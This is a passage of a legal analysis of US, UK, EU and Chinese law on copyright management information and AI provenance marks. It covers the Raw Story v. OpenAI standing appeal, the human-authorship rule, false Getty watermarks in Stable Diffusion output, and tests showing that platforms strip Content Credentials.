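She added that the publishers' real complaint was that OpenAI had used their work without paying. In her view, Congress did not write section 1202(b) to address that harm, and she left open whether some other law does. Her description of what many publishers want is fair, but it is less persuasive as a reason for denying standing, because people often have commercial motives for enforcing a right that Congress gave them for another purpose.

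The publishers proposed a revised complaint with more about what OpenAI knew. In a reply brief, they also relied on a further theory of injury, unjust enrichment, under which a person who profits from misusing someone else's property owes the owner something even if the owner has lost nothing (Raw Story, 2025). McMahon refused to accept the revised complaint in April 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Raw Story Denied Opportunity to Amend OpenAI Copyright Suit* (2025) reported that, in her view, the added details of how OpenAI had put the articles into training sets did not make the harm concrete.

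By then other judges were reaching the opposite result on similar facts. Rakoff had found that The Intercept had standing, and Stein found the same for a group of regional newspapers and the Center for Investigative Reporting in an April opinion (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). Raw Story (2025) asked Stein to reconsider McMahon's decision, complaining that it and AlterNet were the only plaintiffs in the combined litigation denied standing. Stein refused in June, which left the publishers with an appeal. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In Re* (2025), an inconsistency between two rulings was not the "extraordinary circumstance" needed to reopen a final order.

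### The Second Circuit's decision of 4 December 2026

The main issue on appeal was whether the publishers' harm was close enough to an injury that courts have historically recognised. If it was not, the publishers wanted access to OpenAI's records to find out whether the company had passed on their articles. OpenAI replied in its *Brief of Defendants-Appellees* (2025) that the publishers had not alleged a concrete injury. At the March 2026 hearing, Judges Richard Wesley and Dennis Jacobs both questioned OpenAI's lawyer sceptically, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces skeptical Second Circuit panel in Raw Story Media appeal* (2026). The two judges ultimately disagreed.

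The court ruled for the publishers by two votes to one. Wesley wrote for the majority that extracting an article's text, as OpenAI allegedly did to remove the CMI, makes a new copy, which the publishers had not authorised. Unauthorised copying is the traditional injury in copyright law whether or not anyone else sees the copy, so the publishers did not need to show dissemination. The court vacated McMahon's judgment and directed the trial court to let the publishers amend their complaint, according to Raw Story (2026), reporting on its own case.

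Jacobs dissented, arguing that the publishers would have suffered the same alleged harm whether or not the CMI had stayed attached, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*.

The objection has some force. If OpenAI had kept every author's name and copyright notice in its training files, it would still have copied the articles without permission or payment, so it is hard to see the copying as an injury caused by the removal. A supporter of the majority can answer that the copying and the removal were a single act, because OpenAI allegedly removed the names by extracting a copy that left them out. That works for the extracted copy, but Jacobs could still say that a copy with the names in it would have hurt the publishers just as much.

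The majority's reasoning is also narrower than the result suggests. Faisal reports that the court left "for another day" the publishers' broader argument that stripping CMI is an injury in itself. The decision therefore helps people whose CMI was removed during unauthorised copying, but may do little for anyone else.

The photographer would benefit in case B, because the dataset company had no permission to copy her picture and its software removed her name by writing a new file. In case A the platform also wrote a new file, but she had uploaded the picture and probably agreed to let the platform copy it. She would have to show some other injury, such as a lost licence fee, or win the argument that the court postponed. People who publish under open licences are in a less clear position, because they permit copying on conditions. They would have to argue that leaving out the credit made the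 copying unauthorised. The Ninth Circuit's approach in *Doe v. GitHub* may suit them better, since the risk that Copilot would reproduce the programmers' code was enough to give them standing.

### What the trial court still has to decide

The Second Circuit did not decide whether OpenAI broke the law. The publishers must now file their amended complaint, and OpenAI can ask the trial court to dismiss it on other grounds. Several disputes remain:

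- whether writing a new file without the author's name counts as removing the name;
- whether OpenAI left the names out intentionally or simply used software that did not collect them;
- whether it knew, or had reason to know, that this would aid or conceal an infringement;
- whether fair use defeats the claim.

Stein's earlier rulings suggest that the publishers can survive a motion to dismiss if their complaint is detailed enough. In the April 2025 opinion, he allowed removal claims by the regional newspapers and the Center for Investigative Reporting to proceed against OpenAI, but found that *The New York Times* had not stated a valid one. Proving the claims will be harder, since a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

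The publishers' success on standing may bring back the issue of fair use, which they had tried to avoid. They persuaded the appeals court that their injury was unauthorised copying, so OpenAI can now reply that if the copying was fair use, the publishers suffered no injury that the law recognises. The publishers should still keep their standing, because courts normally treat it separately from the question of who should win. But this argument makes it difficult to maintain that their case is only about missing names.

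### People who cannot sue

Section 1203 lets "any person injured by a violation" sue, and its wording does not require that person to own the copyright. This might seem to include the public, since a reader could be misled by a picture that circulates without its source.

A deceived viewer would nevertheless have great difficulty suing under section 1202. If a fraudster crops an agency's name out of its flood photograph and uses the picture to collect money for a disaster that never happened, the fraudster has probably violated the section, because the crop helps to hide an infringement. A donor who loses $200 has a concrete injury, but it comes from the false appeal, and courts also ask whether the statute protects the plaintiff's interest. Section 1202 is part of copyright law and depends on a link to infringement, so a court would probably say that the agency can sue under it and the donor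 must rely on fraud law. If nobody owned the picture, there would be no infringement to conceal and so no violation to sue over.

People who appear in photographs are in a similar position because the copyright normally belongs to the photographer. The man whose portrait Gregory Mango took and BuzzFeed published had no claim over the missing credit. The subject of a photograph may have a claim for invasion of privacy, defamation or commercial use of their likeness, but those claims concern the picture and its use, not the removal of information about its source. Someone who takes a selfie is better off because they usually own the copyright in it. California's platform rule does not require a copyright, but only public officials can enforce it, so a person whose picture loses its provenance data on a platform can complain to the attorney general, who may or may not act.

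## Whether marks on fully AI-generated content have any protection today

In case D, a user generated a picture of a flooded street from a short prompt, stripped its label and Content Credential, and posted it. California's platform rule and the EU's AI Act do not forbid this, though China's ban might. Older US law on copyright, copy protection, contracts and consumer deception does not seem to forbid it either, but some of that law could apply if the facts were slightly different.

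### Why an AI system cannot be an author

In 2019 Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register copyright in a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He listed the Creativity Machine, an AI system he had built, as the picture's only author and himself as its owner. The Copyright Office refused because no human had created the picture, and in March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., agreed. Under the human authorship rule, US copyright protects only works with a human author.

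In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit derived the rule that authors must be human from the Copyright Act as a whole. A copyright belongs to the author as soon as the work exists, so an author must be able to own property. It normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some of the author's rights pass to a widow, widower or children. Other provisions refer to an author's nationality and intentions, whereas the Act mentions machines only as tools. Judge Patricia Millett accepted that no single provision was decisive, since married women in the nineteenth century could be authors even when the law barred them from owning property. But she thought the Act made sense only if authors were human. The Copyright Office had adopted that rule in 1973, three years before Congress passed the Act.

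Millett did not decide whether Thaler was the author because he had built and used the machine. He had told the Copyright Office that the machine made the picture autonomously, and he raised the authorship argument too late. She stressed that people can own copyright in works they make with AI. Wolters Kluwer's commentary *Thaler v. Perlmutter* predicts that the rule will have little practical effect, since applicants can name the AI's user as the author. The Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*), but that refusal sets no precedent.

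### Whether a prompt makes the user an author

The user in case D could claim to be the author of the flooded street image, but the U.S. Copyright Office would probably reject that claim. According to the Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), copyright protects AI output only where a human has determined enough of its expressive elements, and prompts alone are not enough.

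The report illustrates this with an AI-generated picture of a cat in a robe. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the picture included things the prompt asked for, but the prompt had not specified the cat's breed, colouring, pose or expression, or the human hand that appeared for no obvious reason. The Copyright Office reaches the same conclusion even when a user revises the prompt many times. The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little* reports that the Office compares prompting to a throw of the dice.

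*Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (Sookman, 2025) calls the Copyright Office's conclusion on prompts too broad. Pamela Samuelson and two other law professors had told the Office that someone whose detailed instructions shape the output should count as its author. Universal Music took the opposite view, comparing the user to someone who asks a musician friend for a love song and then claims to have co-written it.

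The Office also limited its conclusion to "current generally available technology" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*, 2025). If AI systems start to follow detailed instructions more exactly, people who write long prompts will have a better claim. This would not help the user in case D much, because a short prompt contains few creative choices. Even if the system follows the prompt faithfully, it still has to choose the buildings, the light and the camera angle.

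The next court ruling may come in *Allen v. Perlmutter*. Jason Allen generated a picture with Midjourney, revised it in Photoshop, enlarged it with other software and won first place in the digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. The U.S. Copyright Office refused to register the picture as a whole. In its January 2026 brief, *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment*, the Office told the court that Allen could probably have registered his own changes if he had disclaimed the part Midjourney made, and that it had registered thousands of works created using AI.

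Allen argues that the Copyright Office applied the wrong legal standard to his extensive prompting. The case was still pending in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). Courts interpret the Copyright Act for themselves, so the judge does not have to accept the Office's view of what an author is.

### Why section 1202 does not protect the flooded street

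If nobody is the author of the picture, a claim under section 1202(b) fails in four steps:

1. A picture without a human author has no copyright.
2. Anyone may copy a picture that has no copyright, so copying it is not infringement.
3. Section 1202(b) applies only if the remover knows, or in a civil suit should know, that the removal will aid "an infringement of any right under this title".
4. Removing the label cannot aid infringement of a picture that nobody can infringe.

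A win for Allen would not necessarily change the outcome. If courts decided that prompting can make someone an author, the user in case D might own the picture, and section 1202(b) does not forbid removing marks with the copyright owner's authority. The AI company could not normally object as the owner. OpenAI, for example, assigns its users all its rights in the output, "if any". A ruling that prompters are authors would matter more if a stranger later copied the picture and removed the user's name.

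Three changes to the facts could give section 1202 a role:

- **The user edits the picture.** Suppose the user paints two people in a rowing boat into the flooded street and adds their own name as the artist. Copyright can protect the boat and its passengers. A stranger who deletes the name and sells prints of the whole picture may be liable. A stranger who crops out the boat and the name, and sells only the AI-generated street, has copied nothing that copyright protects.
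- **The picture began as a photograph.** Suppose a photographer uploads her picture of a dry street and asks an AI system to flood it. According to a passage from the Copyright Office's report on LexBlog, someone who puts their own work into an AI system remains the author of whatever part of it is perceptible in the output. Deleting the photographer's name from the flooded version could therefore help someone infringe her rights in the original.
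- **The picture infringes someone else's work.** Suppose the AI output closely copies a news photograph of a real flood, and a website deletes the AI mark to hide how it got the picture. Section 1202(b) refers to "an infringement" and does not expressly require the infringed work to be the one that carried the CMI. The news photographer could argue that the deletion concealed an infringement of her photograph, but this is a possible reading of the statute and not an established one.

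In the first two examples, the strongest claim concerns a person's name. Deleting the "AI-generated" label from the same picture would violate the section only if the label itself counted as CMI.

### Whether AI marks count as copyright management information

To count as CMI, a mark must contain the kinds of information that section 1202(c) lists. Its format is not usually a problem. Debevoise's *Journalists’ Lack of Harm Fatal to DMCA Claims Against AI Developer* (2024) notes that CMI can appear in a watermark or a file's metadata.

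| Mark | Closest category in section 1202(c) | Is it CMI? |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" label | Information identifying the work | Probably not, because the same words fit millions of pictures |
| "Made by model X" | Name of the author | Probably not, because a model cannot be an author |
| Signed edit history | None | Only any names, titles or licence terms in it |
| Unique identifier for the picture | Information identifying the work | Arguably, if the picture counts as a "work" |
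| Watermark that points to a stored record | Numbers or links that refer to CMI | Depends on what the record contains |

Copyright law and provenance technology treat the model's name differently. A 2025 panel discussion in the Copyright Society's *Copyright and Tech Paper Trail* covered digital records that establish "human or non-human authorship". Section 1202 protects the name of an author, but after *Thaler* US copyright law does not recognize non-human authors, so the model's name does not qualify. If there is no copyright to own, the AI company's name does not qualify as the name of a copyright owner either.

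The statutory list of copyright management information (CMI) does not include edit history, such as when someone opened a file, brightened it or removed an object. If the same signed record contains a photographer's name, the name is CMI even though the edit history is not. Deleting the whole record also removes the name, so the photograph's owner can sue over the name without showing that the law protects every entry.

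The best argument that section 1202 protects an AI mark relies on unique identifiers, which California requires AI companies to include in their hidden disclosures. The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* covers the title of a work "and other information identifying the work", and a number that belongs to only one picture identifies it much as a catalogue number identifies a print. A defendant could reply that section 1202 protects only information that accompanies "a work", and that a picture without an author is not a work in the Act's sense. It is unclear whether that reply would succeed, because a novel remains a work after its copyright expires. Even if it failed, a section 1202(b) claim over a fully AI-generated picture would usually fail for lack of an infringement.

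Sierra IP Law's *Copyright Management Information* notes that numbers referring to CMI are themselves CMI. An invisible watermark should therefore qualify if its number leads to a record that names a photographer and her licence terms, and destroying the watermark could count as removal. If the record says only which model made the picture and when, the number doesn't refer to CMI.

The definition of CMI excludes personal information about "a user of a work", and this exclusion may cover the name of the person who wrote the prompt. A prompter who is not the author might count as a user, in which case deleting their name or account number from a file would not remove CMI.

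The Register of Copyrights could perhaps add a statement of AI origin to the list by regulation. This would help if someone removed the statement from a picture that also contained protected human work, and the removal aided infringement. The infringement requirement would still apply, so the image of the flooded street would remain unprotected.

### Why the ban on breaking copy protection does not help

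Section 1201 of the DMCA looks more promising, because it covers more than names and licence terms. It forbids circumventing technology that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film. It also forbids trafficking in tools designed mainly to defeat either these access controls or technology that restricts copying. Sterne Kessler's *Newsrooms vs. Neural Nets* distinguishes these bans from the rules on removing CMI. A successful plaintiff can choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention, device or service.

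The section defines circumvention to include acts that "remove, deactivate, or impair a technological measure". Even if cropping a label or destroying a watermark fits those verbs, the measure must also control access to the work. Under the definition Sookman quotes, a measure controls access only if people ordinarily need to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the owner's authority, to reach the work. Anyone can open the image of the flooded street with or without its label and Content Credential.

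Judge Sidney Stein applied this definition strictly in *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*. Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and Mashable, used robots.txt to ask OpenAI's crawler not to collect its pages. Robots.txt is a file that lists which parts of a website automated programs should leave alone. Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI violated section 1201 by ignoring the file.

Stein dismissed that claim on 15 December 2025. He compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not stop anyone from walking on the lawn. A crawler can read the pages without breaking a lock or supplying a password, so the file does not control access. He also held that ignoring the file's instructions is not circumvention. According to Sookman, this was the first ruling on the question in AI copyright litigation.

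Ziff Davis tried again with more detailed allegations that OpenAI's crawler had followed robots.txt until employees found that this hindered their work, and that OpenAI then reconfigured the crawler to bypass the file. Three days after his first ruling, Stein held that the new allegations made no difference, because robots.txt affects a crawler only if its creator chooses to have it follow the file.

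A provenance mark is even less likely than robots.txt to count as an access control. A site owner can at least use robots.txt to ask some visitors to stay away, while an "AI-generated" label only describes the picture, and removing it gives no one access they lacked. Case D faces a further obstacle because section 1201's ban on circumventing access controls covers only works that copyright protects.

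The outcome could differ if software used a mark to decide whether to open or copy a file. Digital Law Online describes rights information that triggers an access control. Suppose a picture agency encrypts its photographs, and its viewing program decrypts them only when it finds a valid credential. Someone who fakes or disables that check to open a photograph may break section 1201 by circumventing the access control. Deleting a credential from an ordinary, unencrypted picture does not circumvent any access control.

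The gap especially benefits sellers of tools for removing AI marks. Section 1202 contains no ban on tools, and the tool bans in section 1201 do not cover marks that control neither access nor copying. A company could therefore sell a program that removes AI watermarks without the sale itself violating either section. The company would face more risk if customers uploaded photographers' pictures and its own servers removed the names, because it might then be removing CMI itself. Its liability would depend on what it knew.

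### What AI companies' terms of use forbid

A contract can forbid removal even if the picture has no copyright, but only if its terms cover removal. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) prohibit users from representing that output "was human-generated when it was not". If the user in case D posts the flooded street with the caption "I took this from my window", they break that rule. It is less clear whether posting it without a caption breaks the rule, because saying nothing about a picture's origin may not count as a claim that a person made it.

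The same terms bar users from bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations" that OpenAI puts on its services. OpenAI might argue that a watermark is a protective measure. A user could answer that the rule protects the service, and cropping a downloaded picture on their own computer does not interfere with the service.

OpenAI has a more specific ban on removing marks from synthetic voices. Its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, require customers of its Prompt-to-Voice feature to disclose that the speech is AI-generated. Customers must not intentionally remove or alter OpenAI's "indicators of AI origin", and they must require their own users to follow the same rules. The section on images and videos has no equivalent ban, which would make it harder for OpenAI to argue that its general terms already forbid removing marks from images.

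Users must also follow OpenAI's other policies and documentation, which could contain further restrictions. People in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have separate terms. OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, so its terms or documentation must ban tampering with metadata marks.

Like OpenAI's general terms, Google's rules have focused on false claims. Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI forbade people to misrepresent the provenance of content by claiming, in order to deceive, that only a human had created it. Under that wording, removing a label would not break the policy without a false claim and an intention to deceive.

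Even a clear ban in OpenAI's terms would not bind a stranger who downloads the image of the flooded street and crops off its label, because the terms are an agreement between "you and OpenAI". A viewer who believes the image is real is not a party to that agreement either, and would have great difficulty enforcing it.

OpenAI could bring a claim, usually in arbitration, against a user who breaks its terms, but it would struggle to show how much money it lost because of one missing label. Closing the user's account may deter a business that depends on the service, but it does little to deter someone who can switch to another AI company.

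### When removing a mark is deceptive under consumer law

The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive practices in commerce, whether or not anyone owns a copyright. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, the agency needs to show three things:

- a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers;
- that consumers who were misled were acting reasonably in the circumstances;
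- that the point was material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do.

The FTC does not have to prove that the business intended to deceive anyone.

Suppose a company that sells flood barriers removes the label from an AI-generated picture of a flooded street and advertises it as a photograph taken nearby last winter. The FTC would have a good case, because homeowners may reasonably believe the advertisement and a recent flood close to home could persuade them to buy. But the deception lies in the claim that the flood happened, and the case would be much the same if the AI system had never attached a label. The removal would mainly be evidence that the company knew the picture was artificial.

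Omitting an AI label can also be deceptive, but the FTC would have to show that the missing information was likely to affect buyers' decisions. If the company used the flooded street as an obvious illustration, without suggesting that it was a real place, buyers might not care how the company made it.

In case D, the user is not selling anything. The FTC probably has no authority over a private person who posts the picture as a prank or only to influence a vote. Viewers cannot sue under the FTC Act. Many states' consumer protection laws allow private suits, but a viewer would usually have to show a loss connected to a purchase or other transaction.

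Deception law may be more useful, but only against a company that makes promises about marks. If a platform tells its users that it preserves Content Credentials and then deletes them from every upload, the FTC could treat the promise as a misleading claim about the service. The FTC would have to show that the promise was likely to affect people's decision to use the platform, but not that the pictures had human authors.

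## False and distorted watermarks in AI output

Image generators sometimes add false watermarks to their output. Early versions of Stability AI's Stable Diffusion produced pictures with a smeared grey banner that read something like "Getty Images". Getty, a large picture agency, had not made or licensed those pictures. It sued Stability AI in England and the United States, and in both countries it has had more success with its trade mark claims than with its copyright claims.

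### How a model learns to draw a watermark

Getty's websites display each picture under a translucent grey banner with the name Getty Images or iStock, another of the group's brands. On photographs, the photographer's name appears underneath. Customers get a copy without the banner only when they buy a licence, so anyone who collects pictures from the public pages collects the banners too. According to the English judgment in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Smith, 2025), Stability AI admitted that one of the datasets behind Stable Diffusion listed about 12.3 million pictures from Getty's sites.

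Stable Diffusion starts with an image of random noise and removes the noise in steps until the result fits the user's prompt. Numbers called weights control this process, and training adjusts them repeatedly using captioned pictures. If the same banner appears on many different pictures, the weights encode it as an ordinary feature of such pictures. A prompt that resembles their captions can then produce the banner along with the scene. The model has no stored logo to paste in, so the lettering is often garbled.

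The technical experts for both sides agreed that this was the cause. They also explained that repeated training on one watermarked photograph tends to make a model memorise the whole picture, whereas training on many different photographs with the same watermark can teach it to reproduce the watermark without reproducing any particular photograph. A picture agency's watermark is therefore much more likely to appear in AI output than a freelance photographer's, which is on far fewer pictures.

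### The evidence in the English case

Getty dropped its main copyright claims shortly before closing arguments in 2025. It had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, and Stability AI had blocked the prompts that allegedly produced copies of Getty's photographs. Getty's trade mark claim went ahead, based on five UK registrations for the names Getty Images and iStock. It covered model versions 1.1 to 1.4, versions 2.0 and 2.1, the XL series, and version 1.6.

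Mrs Justice Joanna Smith first had to decide, for each version and each mark, whether at least one user in the UK had received a picture with that mark. Getty met this low threshold only for the older versions.

Getty's lawyers had produced many watermarked pictures by using captions from Getty's website as prompts. Smith gave these little weight because she saw no evidence that ordinary users of Stable Diffusion write such prompts. In a sample of 10,000 real prompts, only one matched five or more words of a Getty caption, and it was "a flower in the middle of the desert". She gave more weight to prompts containing "vector art" or "news photo", phrases that ordinary users might choose. Both had produced watermarks in Getty's tests, and people had posted similar results online.

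Stability AI's internal messages also helped Getty. In July 2022, before the first public release, an employee wrote that some kind of Getty-like watermark appeared in architectural pictures "maybe once every 20-25 instances". In March 2023, staff testing an early XL model complained that watermarks were still common. The company then removed watermarked images from the training data, and Smith found no evidence that ordinary users got watermarks from the released XL models or from version 1.6. In its main watermark tests, Getty tried 2,600 times to produce a watermark with those models and failed each time.

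Nobody established how often watermarks appeared. Stability AI ran 1,000 real prompts through four versions of its model, making 4,000 requests to each, and found no watermarks. The experts thought this test probably underestimated the problem and that Getty's tests overestimated it. Stability AI also held more than 243 million images generated by customers on its DreamStudio service, which could have provided a much better estimate. Getty did not pursue them after Stability AI objected to the cost.

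### Where Getty won and lost in England

A trade mark claim in the UK has three main grounds. Under the first, a business infringes by using an identical sign for identical goods or services. Under the second, a similar sign is enough if the public is likely to be confused. The third protects well-known marks against unfair exploitation or damage to their reputation. Smith dismissed Getty's claim on the third ground.

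| Stable Diffusion version | Getty Images mark | iStock mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.4, through Stability AI's own services | No infringement found | Infringement by identical sign and by confusion |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | Infringement by confusion | No evidence that real users saw the mark |
| XL series and 1.6 | No evidence that real users saw the mark | No evidence that real users saw the mark |

Stability AI argued that its users were responsible for the pictures because they wrote the prompts. Smith disagreed because users don't want a watermark, which spoils the picture, and can't control the training data, which Stability AI could have filtered. She did not hold the company responsible for copies of versions 1.1 to 1.4 that people downloaded from the pages of a Munich university research group, because the group had released those copies itself.

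Smith also found that many users would be confused, because some would think Getty had supplied the picture and others that Getty had licensed its photographs for training. In October 2022 a user wrote to Getty to ask whether such pictures were legal to use and how Stable Diffusion licensed Getty's material.

She nevertheless called her findings "historic and extremely limited in scope". They concerned old models and rested on a few example pictures, chiefly one of spaceships with an iStock mark and one of a Japanese temple garden with a Getty mark. Stable Diffusion produces the watermark differently each time, and a watermark too distorted to read does not infringe, so a finding about one picture is little guide to others. In an ordinary trade mark case, the defendant prints the same logo on every product, so one example can represent them all.

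Smith rejected the remaining copyright claim, for secondary infringement, because Stable Diffusion does not store or reproduce Getty's photographs and so is not an "infringing copy". Getty was due to challenge that ruling in the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

### Getty's false CMI claim in the United States

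Getty first sued Stability AI in Delaware in February 2023. In August 2025 it withdrew that case and filed a new one in the Northern District of California, where Stability AI accepted the court's jurisdiction over it. In the new complaint, Getty Images (2025) alleges that Stability AI copied more than 12 million photographs with their captions and metadata. It also accuses the company of removing CMI, but its only claim under section 1202 is for providing false CMI, which subsection (a) forbids.

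A claim over false copyright management information (CMI) requires both knowledge that the CMI is false and intent to aid or hide infringement. To show knowledge, Getty Images (2026) argued that Stability AI was "well aware" of how easily its model produced the watermarks. Stability AI replied at a hearing on 7 April 2026 that this alleged awareness did not matter without an intent to induce infringement, according to Daily Journal's *Stability AI challenges Getty copyright claim over watermark intent standard* (2026).

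Judge Trina Thompson agreed with Stability AI about intent. In her ruling of 23 April, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), she treated the distorted watermarks as false CMI and accepted that Getty had adequately alleged knowledge. But Getty seemed to concede in its complaint that the watermarks were an incidental result of the model's training. Thompson contrasted this with *Splunk v. Cribl*, an earlier software case in which the defendant had allegedly added its own CMI to copied source code on a website to hide the copying and present itself as the owner.

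She dismissed the false CMI claim but gave Getty until 7 May to add allegations about intent. Alleging that Stability AI knew about the watermarks and released the model anyway would probably not be enough, since the complaint already alleged much of that. Getty would need something like evidence that the company kept the watermarks to make unlicensed pictures look licensed. That seems unlikely, because the watermarks embarrassed the company and made copying easier to detect.

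Getty's trademark claims survived because they do not depend on an intent to aid infringement. At this stage, it was enough that the distorted marks might confuse consumers. Stability AI also relied on *Dastar*, in which the Supreme Court refused to let Fox use trademark law to demand credit for an old television series. Thompson held that *Dastar* blocks claims against companies that present someone else's work as their own. Getty objects to roughly the reverse, its name appearing on pictures it did not make. The two sides have chosen retired judge Louis Meisinger as mediator, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Getty Images v. Stability AI*.

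The ruling gives developers an awkward incentive to leave watermarks in their training pictures. Training on watermarked pictures may produce false watermarks, but the intent that subsection (a) requires is hard to prove. Erasing the watermarks first prevents false ones, but the developer may then be liable for removal under subsection (b), which has a lower intent standard, as LexBlog's *Northern District of California Allows Trademark Claims Against AI to Proceed* (2026) notes. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey v. Meta* brought a removal claim of this kind. Developers can avoid both problems by leaving watermarked pictures out of the training data.

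### Two deliberate forgeries

Stability AI did not set out to forge anything. A deliberate forger can mislead people about a picture's origin in either direction.

An official could take a real photograph of police beating a protester, run it through an AI system that adds an AI watermark but changes nothing else, and post the marked copy as proof that the beating never happened. Someone could also give an AI-generated picture of a flooded street a camera's credentials. They might type a camera model into the metadata, or display the picture on a screen and photograph it with a camera that signs its images, which would give the artificial scene a real signature.

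Section 1202(a) would probably cover neither forger. The official wants to make people disbelieve the photograph, not to enable or hide infringement of its copyright, and an AI label may not be CMI. The image of the flooded street has no human author, so it has no copyright to infringe. Even adding a false photographer's name would not usually bring the image under the section, although it could if the image copied a real news photograph and the forger added the name to hide the copying.

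A forger who wants to profit from stolen photographs is easier to hold liable. Suppose a website copies 500 photographs, labels them "AI-generated, free for any use" and offers them to designers. The label includes false terms of use, which are a kind of CMI, and is meant to get people to copy the photographs without a licence. This is much closer to *Splunk* than to Getty's case.

Trade mark law protects the owner of the name that the forger uses. If a seller puts a news agency's watermark on AI pictures, the agency would have a stronger claim than Getty had in England, because a forger would make the lettering clear and want buyers to see it. A camera maker could make a similar claim over its name in a forged credential, but only if buyers' software displays the name, since a mark that nobody sees is unlikely to confuse anyone. The photographer of the beating would have no trade mark claim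 over a plain "AI-generated" label. A person who posts either forgery as a private prank is probably not using anyone's mark in trade.

The newer laws on AI content vary widely in how they treat the two forgeries.

| | Real photograph with a false AI mark | AI picture with a camera's credentials |
|---|---|---|
| California's platform rule | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU, Article 50 | Not covered | Covered if a professional publishes a deepfake without disclosing it |
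| China | Covered if the forgery is malicious | The person must still declare AI content, and must not maliciously hide its label |
| COPIED Act (bill), general ban | Only if the forger alters existing provenance information for a deceptive commercial purpose | The same |
| AI Labeling Act (bill) | Covered if the forger knows the information is false and it is likely to deceive | The same |

The proposed federal AI Labeling Act fits these cases best because liability depends on whether the added information is false, not on whether the picture has an owner. It may not cover someone who photographs a screen, since each statement in the camera's record could be true. California's law is the weakest here because it punishes neither forger and may even protect the false AI mark.

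### Why forgery may be easier to punish than removal

A forged mark is itself evidence that investigators can check against the facts, for example by finding the photographer's original file without the AI watermark. To prove that a mark was removed, they must first show that the picture once had one, which plaintiffs in the AI training cases have often struggled to do.

Forging provenance information is also harder to explain innocently than removing it. Ordinary software routinely deletes metadata to save space, but it seldom writes the name of a camera that did not take the picture. People can have good reasons to remove true information, as when a witness deletes her location, but they rarely need to add false information. A ban on forgery does not force anyone to label their work, so it avoids the compelled speech objection to rules against removing labels. It would still need careful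 limits, because the court in *Kohls v. Bonta* struck down a law against deceptive election content.

Section 1202 does not reflect this difference, because its intent test is stricter for false CMI than for removal, which makes false CMI harder to punish. Congress may have wanted to protect people who credit the wrong photographer by mistake, but the statute already protects them by requiring that they know the credit is false.

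The watermarks in Stable Diffusion's output are the main complication, because they show that software can produce false marks without anyone intending to forge them. A law that punished every false mark would cover these watermarks, but also cases where an editing program wrongly labels a retouched photograph as AI-generated. Requiring intent to deceive would exclude both. Trade mark law handles accidental marks better because it can hold the company responsible without proof of intent, but it does so only for owners of recognised names.

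## Whether legal bans keep marks attached in practice

California's ban on stripping by large platforms starts on 1 January 2027, so nobody can yet compare what platforms do with and without it. The evidence so far is indirect and comes from journalists who uploaded marked AI content to large platforms and checked whether the marks survived, and from others who tried to remove marks on purpose. The upload tests suggest that platforms themselves cause much of the loss, which a law could plausibly change. Deliberate removal looks much harder to prevent.

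### What platforms did with marked AI content

The clearest test is in The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). In October 2025 the newspaper made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed the file had a Content Credential naming Sora and OpenAI. It then used the default settings to post the video to eight large platforms, including YouTube, TikTok, X, Snapchat, LinkedIn and Pinterest. None kept the credential or let users see it. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, in a description viewers had to click to open.

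Although the test used only one video, the result is informative because a platform's software tends to treat similar files alike. A platform that dropped this credential probably dropped most others on videos posted the same way. The losses are also unlikely to be due to chance. If each platform independently kept half of all credentials, the probability of all eight losing this one would be 1 in 256.

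The test did not cover photographs or other upload settings. It also could not show whether invisible watermarks survive. OpenAI said it put them in Sora videos, but at the time only OpenAI could use the detector.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, has run two larger tests. Both measured whether platforms showed viewers a label, not whether the credential stayed in the file. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports the results of the second test.

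| | The Washington Post, October 2025 | Indicator, first audit, 2025 | Indicator, second audit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | One Sora video | 516 posts of AI images and videos | More than 200 AI images and videos |
| Platforms | Eight | Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok, YouTube | The same five |
| Credentials kept | None | Not measured | Not measured |
| AI content labelled | On one platform, out of immediate view | 169 posts, or 33%. Pinterest did best, with 55% of AI images | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
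| Main limit | A single file, and video only | A label does not show that the credential survived | The same |

A platform can read a credential, add a label and then delete the credential, or it can keep the credential without showing viewers anything. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who has helped lead work on the C2PA standard, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. LinkedIn's 67% therefore does not measure how many credentials LinkedIn preserved.

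Some content also went unlabelled because the AI company had not marked it properly. In the second audit, Indicator found that Meta did not seem to attach Content Credentials to images and videos from its own generator at meta.ai. A duty to mark AI output would address this problem, but a ban on stripping would not. Whether a label appeared also depended on the device used to upload the content.

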